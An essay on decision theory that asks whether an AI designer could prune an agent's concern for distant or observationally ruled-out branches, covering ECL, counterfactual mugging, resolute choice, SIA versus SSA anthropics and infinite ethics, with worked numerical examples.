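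In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler gives a reason to expect an unfavourable ratio. He accepts the argument for ECL in theory but thinks it should rarely change what people do. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Agents that meet all these conditions probably do so because they share an origin, much as two animals that look and behave alike are usually related. A shared origin would also tend to give them similar values. In Buhler's example, Alice after lunch is much more likely to be linked to Alice before lunch than to a stranger on another world who happens to accept superrationality. Even the two Alices might not be linked, since small differences in mood or presentation could lead them to different conclusions.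 Buhler has since come to disagree with parts of the essay.

The lunch comparison shows that Alice's link to herself is stronger than her link to a stranger, but there is only one earlier Alice and there may be a great many strangers. Buhler's argument needs an agent's total influence on agents with other values to be small compared with its total influence on agents who share its values. That seems quite possible, but neither he nor his opponents have a way to measure it.

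### Finding the same decision

The agent and the ruler must also see themselves as facing the same decision. "Plant forests" and "build libraries" count as the same action only under a description such as "pursue my own good". The choice of description can reverse what the agent should do. If the agent's planting forests were evidence that the ruler plants forests too, the agent would have good reason to plant only forests.

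Oesterheld discusses a player called Dennis who would like the rule to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't share Dennis's reason for adopting this rule, but they have an analogous reason to exempt themselves, so if Dennis acts on his, he should expect them to act on theirs. This explains why a self-serving rule fails, but it doesn't establish that distant agents will settle on a rule that works.

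Nguyen and Aldred concede that agents with different options may disagree about which action counts as cooperating, or even about what it would mean to do nothing. They mention unpublished work according to which this problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. They reply that many agents would find it natural to make the same general commitment, which is to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone who takes part. Agents could make that commitment whatever their options are. One commenter on the post agrees that a great deal depends on this claim but is not persuaded by it.

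Cooperation between agents with different values is harder to justify under FDT than under EDT. Goals are among the inputs to a decision function, so the agent and the ruler strictly speaking have different inputs, and supposing a different output for one doesn't change the other's choice. Choosing a policy for every possible set of goals doesn't obviously help, because the best policy for forests is for everybody to plant them, which repeats Dennis's mistake. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge in a footnote that FDT may not entail the broad cooperation its proponents want. Unless its proponents can justify a looser standard of sameness, the colony is idle for an FDT agent whose ruler has different values, and the designer can safely prune it if utility is separable.

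Even under EDT, thinking about the correlation might weaken it. Another commenter points out that the agent and the ruler differ if only the agent reasons about ECL. The correlation has to hold between the outcomes of their reasoning, including the agent's current reasoning about the correlation. Treutlein sees the same circularity. The agent can't first work out p and q and then choose, because the ruler is trying to work out the same thing about the agent, and how each intends to respond affects the answer. The forest example leaves out this hardest part of the problem by taking p and q as given.

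### What the distant agents want

An agent that accepts all this still has to know whom to help and how. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what distant agents value. Lukas Gloor writes in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018) that a value system's weight in the compromise might depend partly on how much its holders know about others and how well others know about them. Gloor also raises the possibility of a world where all evolved beings hold the same values, which would leave its inhabitants little basis for guessing at any others.

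Buhler thinks the evidence from evolution is about the wrong population. It might be informative about superrational agents in general, but an agent needs to know about those whose decisions are linked to its own, and these are probably unrepresentative. Any linked agents with different values would have reached those values by some narrow and unpredictable route. An agent that guesses wrong gives up part of what it cares about and gets nothing in return. Buhler therefore recommends that people keep pursuing their original goals unless strong evidence turns up.

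Nguyen and Aldred would instead leave the details for later and favour actions that a broad range of agents would welcome and that do little harm to one's own values. They suggest taking a more pluralistic view of morality and making advanced AI systems cooperative. This makes guessing wrong less harmful, but it also means ECL makes less difference, since many people already have other reasons to do these things.

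They also consider the worry that a choice might have acausal effects so strange that nobody could tell whether they are good or bad. They answer that ignoring ECL doesn't make those effects go away. That is a fair reply to somebody who cares about the whole world, but an agent that cares only about its own region can disregard the effects, because none of them reach anything it values.

The ruler doesn't have to be both someone the agent can help and someone who can help the agent. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help superrational agents who can do nothing in return, because it may be correlated with others who can help it but whom it can't reach. Nguyen and Aldred give a case in which Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. One reason is that Alice wants help from Bob, whose choice she influences,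 so she wants him to follow the rule "help whoever influences you". If Alice follows the same rule, she helps Charlie.

But an agent can be helped only if it values something the helper can affect. If the ruler wants libraries only for its own people to read in, a library beyond the horizon is useless to it. Nguyen and Aldred note that we can't help distant agents who want to eat ice cream themselves, but could help agents who want there to be green triangles in our part of the universe. Oesterheld likewise excludes agents who don't care about our region. The designer's edit would put the agent in that group. The agent would no longer gain anything by building libraries, and any forests the ruler still planted for its sake would be worth nothing to it.

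## Branches that observation has ruled out

An agent cannot causally affect the colony because it is too far away, but it also cannot causally affect things it has learned never happened. When a coin lands heads, an agent normally stops giving weight to whatever would have followed tails. This has the same effect on its choices as if the designer had deleted part of its utility function, though hardly anybody would call it a change in the agent's values.

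### Updating as a kind of pruning

Suppose the agent will see a coin land heads (H) or tails (T) and then act. Before the toss, the expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = P(H) · E[U | H, f] + P(T) · E[U | T, f]

An agent that sees heads and updates gives tails a probability of zero, so it compares its options by E[U | H, f] alone. It would rank them the same way if it had kept its prior probabilities and the designer had pruned every distinction among the tails outcomes by giving them all the same utility.

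This is harmless if the second term does not depend on what the agent would do after heads, since it is then a constant, like the colony's term in the baseline theorem. Separability holds here without an extra assumption because expected utility is already a sum over branches.

An example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* meets this condition. An urn holds five red and five white balls. As each ball comes out, an AI states a probability that it is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The AI never updates. It looks for the rule that scores best on average over every order in which the balls could come out. Let q be its stated probability for the second ball when the first was red. Half of the orders start with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too, so the part of the average that involves q is

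½ · [4/9 · log q + 5/9 · log(1 − q)]

This is highest at q = 4/9, which is also what an agent that updated on the first ball would say. The orders that start with white don't involve q, so the agent can keep or drop them.

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging violates the condition. In Dai's version, the AI starts with a balance of 100, and its utility is its final balance. If a fair coin lands heads, the AI can give up 100. If it lands tails, a predictor called Omega works out whether the AI would have given up 100 on heads, and adds 10,000 to its balance if so.

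| Answer to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before the coin flip, paying has an expected value 4,950 higher than refusing. Once the AI has seen heads, it knows it will never get the 10,000, and paying only reduces its balance from 100 to 0. An agent that updates on this observation refuses, while an updateless agent pays because its answer to "heads" still determines what happens on tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this as two equally weighted universes that both depend on the one decision.

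The advantage of paying over refusing again splits into a local part, L = ½ · (0 − 100) = −50 from the heads branch, and a distant part, D = ½ · (10,100 − 100) = 5,000 from the tails branch. An agent that updates on seeing heads leaves D out of its calculation.

The agent will pay only if it still values a tails branch in which Omega adds the money at more than 100 above one in which Omega doesn't. It can lose every other preference about the tails branch, such as one about the weather there, and still pay.

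Omega doesn't have to be very reliable. If paying on heads raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by a fraction k, then D is 5,000k, which exceeds the loss of 50 when k is above 1%. A predictor that is right 51% of the time, whichever way the agent would answer, is enough. If the predictor is perfect but the coin is unfair, paying is still better whenever the prior chance of tails is above 1 in 101.

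The agent can ignore the tails branch when making a choice if nothing in that branch depends on the choice. For example, if Omega predicts only whether the agent pays, then after heads the agent could decide what to do with the rest of its day without considering tails.

The timing of an edit matters too. Suppose the designer programs the agent to delete its preferences about tails as soon as it sees heads. Omega predicts that the program, given "heads", will delete those preferences and then refuse to pay, so the agent gets nothing extra on tails and averages 100. If the program deletes them only after the agent has paid, the deletion does not lower its average unless some later choice is tied to the tails branch in the same way.

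### The older dispute in choice theory

Economists and philosophers were arguing about discarded branches two decades before Dai's post. They represented choices over time as a decision tree, with nodes where the agent moves, nodes where chance moves, and outcomes at the ends. The economist Peter Hammond defended a principle he called consequentialism, which in this setting means an agent at any node should consider only the part of the tree that remains. Hammond (2022) restates the approach with "continuation subtrees" and asks which preferences allow an agent to avoid consequences it could predictably regret.

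Hammond found that an agent that follows this principle and sticks to its plans must essentially maximise expected utility. The best-known case against such agents is the Allais paradox. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews an argument by Howard Raiffa that presents the paradox in two stages. The agent has an 11% chance of getting to choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise it gets a fixed prize, which is $1 million in one version and nothing in the other. When the equivalent lotteries are offered in a single stage, people usually choose the certain million in the first version and the gamble in the second. But once the agent reaches the choice, what remains is identical in both versions. If it considers only that, it will choose the same way in both, and so break one of its two plans.

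Hammond's principles rule out non-expected utility preferences. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, kept the preferences and rejected consequentialism instead. He argued that a risk the agent has already borne can still be relevant to what the agent should do next.

In his best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to pick one. She announces that heads means Abigail and tails means Benjamin. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother looked only at what remains, she would face the same choice she started with, so she should toss again, and presumably again after that. Instead, she counts the toss she has already made and gives the treat to Abigail, which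 leaves each child with a 50% chance overall. A second toss would have cut Abigail's chance to 25%.

This case is more like the average view of welfare than like counterfactual mugging, because nothing that would have happened after tails depends on what the mother does now. The tails branch matters because it affects how fair the heads outcome is, just as the welfare of distant people affected whether a new life at welfare 6 was an improvement.

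Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, argues that such an agent must also consider what it would have chosen in the other branch. Part of his example goes as follows. After either result of a coin toss, an agent can take $40 or an even chance of $100. It puts extra value on certainty, as many people do, and a standard formula for such preferences scores its plans like this:

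| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Take the $40 after either result | 25.7 |
| Gamble after either result | 24.2 |
| Take the $40 after one result and gamble after the other | 23.9 |

After heads, the $40 is better if the agent would have taken the $40 after tails, and the gamble is better if it would have gambled after tails. The usual method holds the other branch's choice fixed. Wakker pairs each option with the best choice for it in the other branch, so the agent compares 25.7 with 24.2 and takes the $40. He says anybody who dislikes this result should blame the practice of sticking to prior plans, which he assumes but doesn't defend.

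The philosopher Edward McClennen called that practice resolute choice. Lotito illustrates it with Hammond's example of someone considering an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, and would rather never start than become addicted. Once they start, they will prefer to continue. A myopic person starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops because that was the plan, even though by then they would prefer to continue.

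In counterfactual mugging, the myopic agent plans to pay and then refuses. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse, so it doesn't plan to pay. Both end up with 100 whichever way the coin lands. The resolute agent pays and ends up with 5,050 on average. Wakker's recipe for resolute choice is to list every strategy, work out the probabilities of the outcomes each produces, choose the best strategy and follow it throughout. This is very close to the search over policies in later versions of UDT, except in how it values the outcomes.

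The parallel fails because an updateless agent and Machina's mother consider the other branch for different reasons. An updateless agent that maximises expected utility values each branch separately, and it considers the tails branch only because Omega responds to its policy. Without Omega it would update on the toss, whereas Machina's mother would still take the first toss into account. The updateless agent can therefore ignore even a recent branch if nothing there depends on its choice, which is an easier test than resolute choice allows. Wakker calls resolute choice intractable because the present decision depends on everything that might have happened and didn't, and Machina could suggest only that events from long ago may matter too little to consider.

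Hammond's result doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging either. In his trees, the probabilities at chance nodes are fixed in advance, and each outcome depends only on the path leading to it. An expected utility maximiser there can consider only the remaining part of the tree and still keep to its plans. In counterfactual mugging, the outcome after tails depends on what the agent would have done at a node on a different path, so even an expected utility maximiser has to give up either consequentialism or its plan to pay.

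Resolute choice also seems to require that someone has made a resolution. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts theories like UDT as something like cooperating with one's past self, and claims that this is less counterintuitive and gives the same results. But the reframing is awkward for an AI switched on after the coin has landed, because it has no past self to cooperate with. Under UDT it should still pay, since it can calculate from the prior standpoint without ever having occupied it. McClennen's view may not require a past resolution, however. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds two ideas in McClennen's book, an ability to make internal commitments and a particular sensitivity to the history of the choice, and thinks they can be separated.

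The same commenter points out that sophisticated choice is already consistent, since a sophisticated agent never makes a plan it will break. Dai replies that sophisticated choice fails a different test, which he calls self-endorsement. Before the coin lands, a sophisticated agent that could rewrite itself would turn itself into an agent that pays, and would pay almost 4,950 to do so. So before the toss, the agent would prefer to have a different theory of choice. The two sides dispute whether an agent that never made the change should act on that theory after the toss.

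### Beliefs or degrees of caring

The calculation in favor of paying gives the tails branch a weight of one half. The natural reading of this weight is as a belief that the coin might land tails, but Dai considers others in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). Perhaps only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Perhaps all of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in, measures of how real each world is, or measures of how much the agent cares about each.

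Dai thinks every reading makes the weights arbitrary. For example, one might give each world the probability that a general-purpose computer would produce it from random input. These probabilities depend on the choice of computer, and an agent that has observed nothing has no grounds for choosing one. Dai leans towards the caring reading because values, unlike beliefs, may be allowed to be arbitrary.

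The agent's choices can't show whether its weights are beliefs or degrees of caring, since expected utility depends only on the product of weight and utility, but the two readings have different implications for discarding a branch. If only one world is real and the weights are beliefs, an agent that sees heads learns that nobody ever received the 10,000. Dropping the tails branch corrects a belief, and anyone who wants the agent to pay has to explain why it should act on a probability it no longer holds. If the weights are degrees of caring, the agent learns which world its present choice is in, but the tails world is as real as before. Dropping it means ceasing to care about a real place, which is what the designer proposed to do with the colony.

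On the caring reading, the agent can also refuse to pay without making a mistake if it cares about the heads world more than a hundred times as much as the tails world, because losing 100 on heads then outweighs gaining 10,000 on tails. But it must have cared in those proportions before the coin landed. An agent that cares about whichever world it turns out to be in would refuse on heads but care mostly about the tails world if it saw tails, so no fixed set of weights describes it. Dai has since listed this among UDT's unsolved problems, because people do seem to care especially about the situation they find themselves in. UDT sets the problem aside by defining the utility function over whole histories.

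A commenter on Dai's post asks why, if no fact settles the weights, an agent shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well and prune the ones that are hard to improve. Dai answers that the weights express what the agent already cares about, so it can't reset them for convenience, just as it wouldn't rewrite its utility function to make every outcome infinitely good. He asks whether the commenter, on learning that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, they already care more about simple, orderly worlds. This is a good reply to somebody with ordinary preferences, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must have them.

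### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Suppose that Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for 100. If it is odd, Omega pays 10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. Before calculating the digit, the agent thinks even and odd are equally likely, so the expected values are 5,050 and 100 as before. Then it finds that the digit is even, so the odd branch is logically impossible as well as unreal.

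It is unclear whether UDT tells the agent to pay. Dai's 2009 algorithm uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to assign probabilities when an input arrives, and he left open how it should work. If the subroutine has calculated the digit by then, it gives the odd branch no weight and the agent refuses. So an algorithm that doesn't update on its observations can still update on mathematical facts.

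An agent that pays has to choose from the standpoint of an earlier stage of its own reasoning, and how early that stage should be has to be specified. Few people would want the agent to pay if Omega had asked whether 7 is even. But at a stage early enough to be unsure whether 7 is even, it may not yet know enough arithmetic to compare 5,050 with 100. Both readings of the weights are also strained, because the belief reading has the agent act on a probability that perfect reasoning would never have given it, and the caring reading requires it to care about a world that could not exist.

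Another commenter on Soto's essay suggests updating on computations but not on observations, as a compromise. An agent that did this would never have reason to avoid thinking. It would still pay when the coin is ordinary. The designer could therefore delete the agent's preferences about the odd branch once the agent had calculated the digit, but not its preferences about tails. The commenter accepts that the agent would do badly in a world full of mathematical coins, but doubts that such worlds are common and thinks the agent could sometimes protect itself by committing in advance.

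Soto raises two main difficulties. First, philosophers since Quine have doubted that there is a sharp line between learning a fact about the world and working out a consequence of what one already knows. Second, other agents may still try to gain by not updating on their own calculations, and an agent that does update could lose out when bargaining with them. The commenter replies that the line is clear enough for an agent with a defined channel for observations, since whatever it calculates internally counts as computation. That seems right for an idealised program. The second difficulty is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on where the line falls.

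### Objections to updatelessness

Many decision theorists accept that an agent who would pay does better on average, but deny that this makes paying rational. Schwarz illustrates this standard view in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a case of blackmail. Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's. If she blackmails him, he is better off paying her than exposing her, because exposing her would make his secret public. If she knew that he would expose her anyway, she wouldn't blackmail him.

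This resembles counterfactual mugging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Donald loses 10 if he pays and 30 if he is exposed. Stormy blackmails him if she expects him to pay, and she predicts him correctly 90% of the time. He then loses 9 on average with a policy of paying and 3 with a policy of refusing. Once she has blackmailed him, however, he loses 30 by refusing and 10 by paying. An updateless Donald refuses because he still gives weight to a branch in which Stormy left him alone.

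On the standard view, Donald should pay, and it is his bad luck that Stormy can predict him. Arbital describes the disagreement as one about which problems fairly test a decision theory. If the theory updates, a problem is fair only when the agent's payoff depends solely on what it does given the observations it actually receives. If the theory is updateless, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do given other observations. Counterfactual mugging is fair only by the updateless standard, so an agent's average winnings in it can't settle which kind of theory is better. A designer who wants the agent to win as much as possible has less reason to care which standard is right, since Omega will respond to the agent's policy either way.

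Soto raises a different kind of objection, which applies even to someone who thinks paying is correct. He questions the hope that very capable AI systems will avoid conflict with each other by being updateless, arguing that updatelessness involves a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns can adapt to its circumstances, but others may exploit that dependence. Ignoring what it learns prevents this kind of exploitation but may leave the agent stuck with a policy suited to circumstances it isn't in.

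The game of Chicken shows what can go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. (These numbers are again illustrative.) The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other driver can predict its policy, and a 10% chance that the other driver is already committed to going straight. A driver who can predict the agent's policy will swerve if the agent is bound to go straight, and will otherwise go straight. A policy of swerving whenever the other driver goes straight is worth 1. A policy of going straight regardless is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, so an updateless agent goes straight.

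If two such agents meet, each with these beliefs about the other, they crash, even if each can see that the other is committed. Each still gives 90% of its weight to branches that this observation has ruled out. An agent that updated would swerve and get 1. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that still gives weight to a ruled-out branch loses 100 on heads but gains 10,000 on tails. When the two agents crash, the branch that would justify the loss exists only in each agent's mistaken prior.

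Replying to Soto, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because it reacts to news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that this doesn't remove the trade-off, because the agent still has to use its prior to decide which actions should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate.

Soto also considers whether sufficiently intelligent agents could avoid the problem. He thinks intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. Avoiding a commitment race is more like beating a copy of oneself at Go, because the other side also gets better at looking for an advantage. But he doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble. The two drivers would not have crashed if their priors had given more weight to meeting each other. The objection seems strongest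 against an agent that fixes its prior early and knows little about the others it will meet.

Dai himself is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. He now thinks its main lesson may be that decision theory is more puzzling than anybody had realised. His list of open problems includes caring about one's own situation, commitment races, the lack of a workable way to be updateless about mathematics, and the question of where an agent's weights on worlds come from.

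He also describes a case in which a CDT agent would not want to change. Suppose that two UDT agents and one CDT agent know how many of each there are but not who is who, and that two of them, chosen at random, play the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A UDT agent has an even chance of facing the other UDT agent, so it cooperates, for an expected $500,000. The CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. If it became a UDT agent, all three would cooperate and it would get $1,000,000. One reply is that anyone profits when others wrongly think their choices are linked to his, and that this is no more a defect in UDT than successful cheating is a defect in honesty. This explains why the CDT agent does well but gives it no reason to switch, and Dai's objection to sophisticated choice was that agents who use it would want to switch.

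## Unknown and infinite numbers of copies

Copies in identical circumstances cancel out of an agent's decision when their number is fixed. But an agent seldom knows how many copies it has, and the copies do not cancel out if their number differs between the possibilities it is weighing.

Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, it is the only instance of its program. Under the second, there are 100 instances with the same input, 99 of them beyond the horizon. A certain act gains 10 for each instance that performs it under the first hypothesis, and loses 1 for each under the second. Refusing is worth nothing either way. The act's expected value depends on which instances the agent counts:

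Counting one instance: ½ · 10 − ½ · 1 = 4.5

Counting all instances: ½ · 10 − ½ · 100 = −45

The original agent refuses and the pruned agent accepts, even though value is separable and the copies' circumstances are identical under each hypothesis.

The value of the act now also depends on how much the agent cares about its copies. If the agent gives each of its 99 copies w times the weight it gives itself, the act is worth 5 − ½ · (1 + 99w). This is negative only when w is above 1/11, so an agent that cares about each copy a twentieth as much as about itself should accept.

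### Moving the copies from values into beliefs

The best defence of pruning is that the pruned agent used the wrong probabilities. Of the 101 instances that the two hypotheses describe, 100 exist under the second, so perhaps an agent that finds itself existing should expect to be one of those. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes this precise. In Armstrong's formulation, an observer should reason as if somebody had picked it at random from all the observers that might exist, for all it knows. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the number of instances it contains and then rescales, which gives 1/101 for the first hypothesis and 100/101 for the second. Counting only its own surroundings, it now values the act at

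(1/101) · 10 − (100/101) · 1 ≈ −0.89

and refuses, as the original agent did.

This agreement isn't a coincidence. Write P(h) for the probability of hypothesis h, N(h) for the number of instances under it, and u(h, a) for the local value of act a. The pruned agent's score under SIA is

Σ P(h) · N(h) · u(h, a) ÷ Σ P(h) · N(h)

The numerator is the original agent's total, −45 here. The denominator is the expected number of instances, 50.5. It is the same for every act, so dividing by it can't change how the acts rank. The designer can therefore delete the copies' welfare from the agent's values if the agent forms its beliefs by SIA. But the agent still has to estimate how many copies lie beyond the horizon, since its credences now depend on that number.

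The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). An SSA agent keeps the ordinary odds between possible worlds and treats itself as a random pick only among the observers within each world. In the example, it stays at even odds, values the act at 4.5 and accepts, so the edit also fails under SSA.

An agent that adopts SIA also has to stop counting its copies. Suppose the gain under the first hypothesis is 200 instead of 10. The original agent's total is then 100 − 50 = 50, so it should accept. If it adopts SIA but keeps counting every instance, its total is 200/101 − 100 · (100/101) ≈ −97, and it refuses because it has counted the 100 instances twice. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA. The designer should therefore make both changes or neither.

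### How the answer depends on what the copies value

Armstrong's own proposal, anthropic decision theory, does not use self-locating probabilities. The agent uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, takes into account that its copies' decisions match its own, and maximises whatever it values. Armstrong tests this on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

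If she values the total winnings of all her wakings, buying is worth ½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay at most £2/3, as an SIA believer would. If she values the average, buying is worth ½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x, so she should pay at most £1/2, as an SSA believer would.

The average agent's price also depends on people the coupon doesn't affect, because they count in the average. If there are Ω of them, solving Armstrong's expression for the price at which she is indifferent gives (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is £1/2 when there is nobody else, about £0.57 with one other person and about £0.66 with a hundred. When Ω is large enough, she acts almost as if she valued total welfare, as did the causal agent that valued average welfare.

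Selfish agents are harder to classify because selfishness can mean two things. Suppose the experiment creates both Sleeping Beauty and Snow White on tails, but only one of them, picked at random, on heads. The two are identical apart from their names. If Beauty cares only about the physical person Beauty, she gives no weight to a heads world containing only Snow White, and she pays up to £2/3. If she cares about whichever psychologically identical person exists on heads, she pays up to £1/2.

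The designer faces the same ambiguity. Suppose that one of 100 machines, picked at random, runs the program under the first hypothesis, and all 100 run it under the second. If the edited agent values one particular machine's surroundings, and evaluates its policy from a standpoint at which that machine might never run, the act is worth ½ · (1/100) · 10 − ½ · 1 = −0.45, so the agent refuses even without using SIA. If it values the surroundings of whichever machine it turns out to be, and keeps even odds, it accepts. Naming a region therefore works here, although it went wrong when the copies couldn't tell two differing regions apart.

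In Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion are equally likely given known physics. The philosopher uses SIA to bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even when strong experimental evidence supports the smaller one. Armstrong finds the bet reasonable for somebody who values total wellbeing, provided the larger universe holds a trillion trillion times as many philosophers making the same bet, because each win or loss there is repeated that many times. If each universe contains just one such philosopher, the extra observers make no difference to the odds.

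So an agent that values the total can make this bet while believing that the two universes are equally likely, but an agent with the designer's edit makes it only if it is almost certain of the larger one. That is fine if SIA is the right way to form beliefs, but philosophers dispute SIA. If it is wrong, the edited agent might give bad advice to someone who asks whether the experiment is worth running.

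### Best policies and merely stable ones

Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proves a more general link between SIA and updatelessness. In her model, an agent moves through a series of states, sees an observation in each, and acts without remembering earlier ones. Several states may produce the same observation, so one policy can govern many instances. Utility depends on the final state, and the expected number of steps is finite.

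Taylor shows that if a policy is best by UDT's standard, each action it takes on an observation must have the best causal consequences, given SIA credences about which state the agent is in and given that the agent follows the policy everywhere else. If another action had better causal consequences, the agent could shift a little probability to it. The effect on overall expected utility is the sum, over all the times the agent sees that observation, of what it gains by switching just that once. This sum is proportional to the other action's causal advantage under SIA, which is positive, so the original policy wasn't the best.

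*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the idea to the original two-box problem, in which the agent can't see whether the second box is full. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original gains an expected 0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000 = $499,500 by leaving the $1,000, because leaving it in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box. This depends on the agent caring about the original's winnings when it suspects that it is the simulation. An agent edited to care only about its own surroundings would not have this reason to leave the $1,000.

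Taylor's theorem supports CDT more than it supports pruning, because the agent in the theorem keeps a utility function over the whole outcome and changes only its beliefs. Deriving a purely local utility function also requires separability.

For example, suppose that each of the 100 instances under the second hypothesis guards a copy of the same book. The agent values the book's survival at 5, and one surviving copy anywhere is enough. The act still gains 10 under the first hypothesis, where no book is at stake, but under the second it burns the local copy. If each instance performs the act with probability p, independently of the others, expected utility is

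5p − 2.5p¹⁰⁰

This is highest, at about 4.76, when p is about 96%. Always acting is worth 2.5 and never acting is worth 0. A pruned agent that values its own copy of the book at 5 refuses under SIA, since 10/101 is far less than 500/101, and always acts under SSA. No other credence would make it prefer 96%, because its score is linear in p. If its credence in the first hypothesis is 1/3, it is indifferent between all values of p. Otherwise it prefers either 0% or 100%.

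A causal agent that uses SIA but still cares whether the book survives anywhere can endorse the 96% policy. Its own act destroys the last copy only if the other 99 instances have all acted, and the chance of that is about 2%. The expected loss is (100/101) · 0.02 · 5, and the expected gain is (1/101) · 10. Both are about 0.099, so the agent has no reason to depart from the policy.

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, since a policy can pass the causal test without being the best. Cooper and colleagues give a striking case, a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model her as running three simulations of Dorothea at each decision, then doing what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. This makes six simulations and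 one original, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. Three policies pass the test:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected utility, from their payoffs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst, but a causal agent that expects to follow either has no reason to deviate. It needs some other way to choose between them. A UDT agent can choose because it compares whole policies.

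The designer can avoid this problem in simple cases. Suppose value is a sum over instances, each instance's result depends only on its own action, the choice doesn't change the number of instances, and all instances have the same input. Then overall expected utility is linear in the probability of acting, and a policy that passes the test is also the best. SIA makes pruning work under these same conditions, provided the expected number of instances is also finite.

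Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to near-copies. An agent's credence in being a given near-copy depends partly on how strongly that near-copy's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. A copy that chooses at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise does what the agent would do, can count as 0.8 of an instance. Their method requires this response to be smooth. They prove that if the near-copy's behaviour can jump, for instance when the agent's probability of cooperating crosses a threshold, then in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes a causal agent endorse the best policy. A theory is reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that, if it is that copy, its choice affects what the copy does, and gives no credence to being in situations that can't occur.

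### The case for infinitely many copies

Armstrong points out that SIA breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. This can happen even if the agent is certain that the actual number is finite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of two instances, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, so the expected number is infinite and the agent can't rescale its credences by dividing by it. Anthropic decision theory doesn't need this division, and Armstrong says the theory still works if, for example, the agent's utility is bounded.

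The number of copies may well be infinite. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, argues that the universe is probably infinite and contains infinitely many planets and people. He also considers it empirically plausible that it contains infinitely many exact copies of any given person. An infinite universe will almost certainly produce infinitely many duplicates if every large enough region has at least some minimum chance of producing one, whatever happens elsewhere. Without that condition it might produce none, since an infinite universe could contain only barren planets. Bostrom warned that cosmology was in flux, and the conclusion is an inference from theory that can't be checked by direct observation. Joe Carlsmith's later *On infinite ethics* still treats a universe with infinitely many observers as a live hypothesis and reports that some people consider it the leading one.

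Bostrom's main concern is ethical. If the world already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, adding or removing a finite amount changes neither total. Someone who judges acts by the total value of the world would have to be indifferent between causing a famine and ending one. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis" and thinks any theory that implies it must be revised or rejected.

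### Counting only what one's acts cause

Bostrom considers the causal restriction mentioned earlier as one remedy. He states it as a causal domain rule, under which the agent adds up only the changes its acts cause. In his example, the people in an endless line alternate between welfare 1 and welfare −1, and the agent can raise one person from 1 to 2. Total welfare is undefined before and after, so comparing totals gives no reason to act. Under the causal rule, the agent counts a gain of 1 and helps. The rule is attractive because relativity confines an agent's influence to its future light cone (the places a signal from it could still reach), and cosmology suggests that this region contains only finitely many lives.

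Bostrom finds the rule agreeable but not sufficient. It requires people to do good even when this doesn't make the world better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that acts matter because they improve the world. More seriously, it doesn't reliably prevent paralysis, because a sensible agent gives some probability to current physics being wrong and its acts having infinitely many effects. However small that probability is, the expected value of those effects is infinite or undefined.

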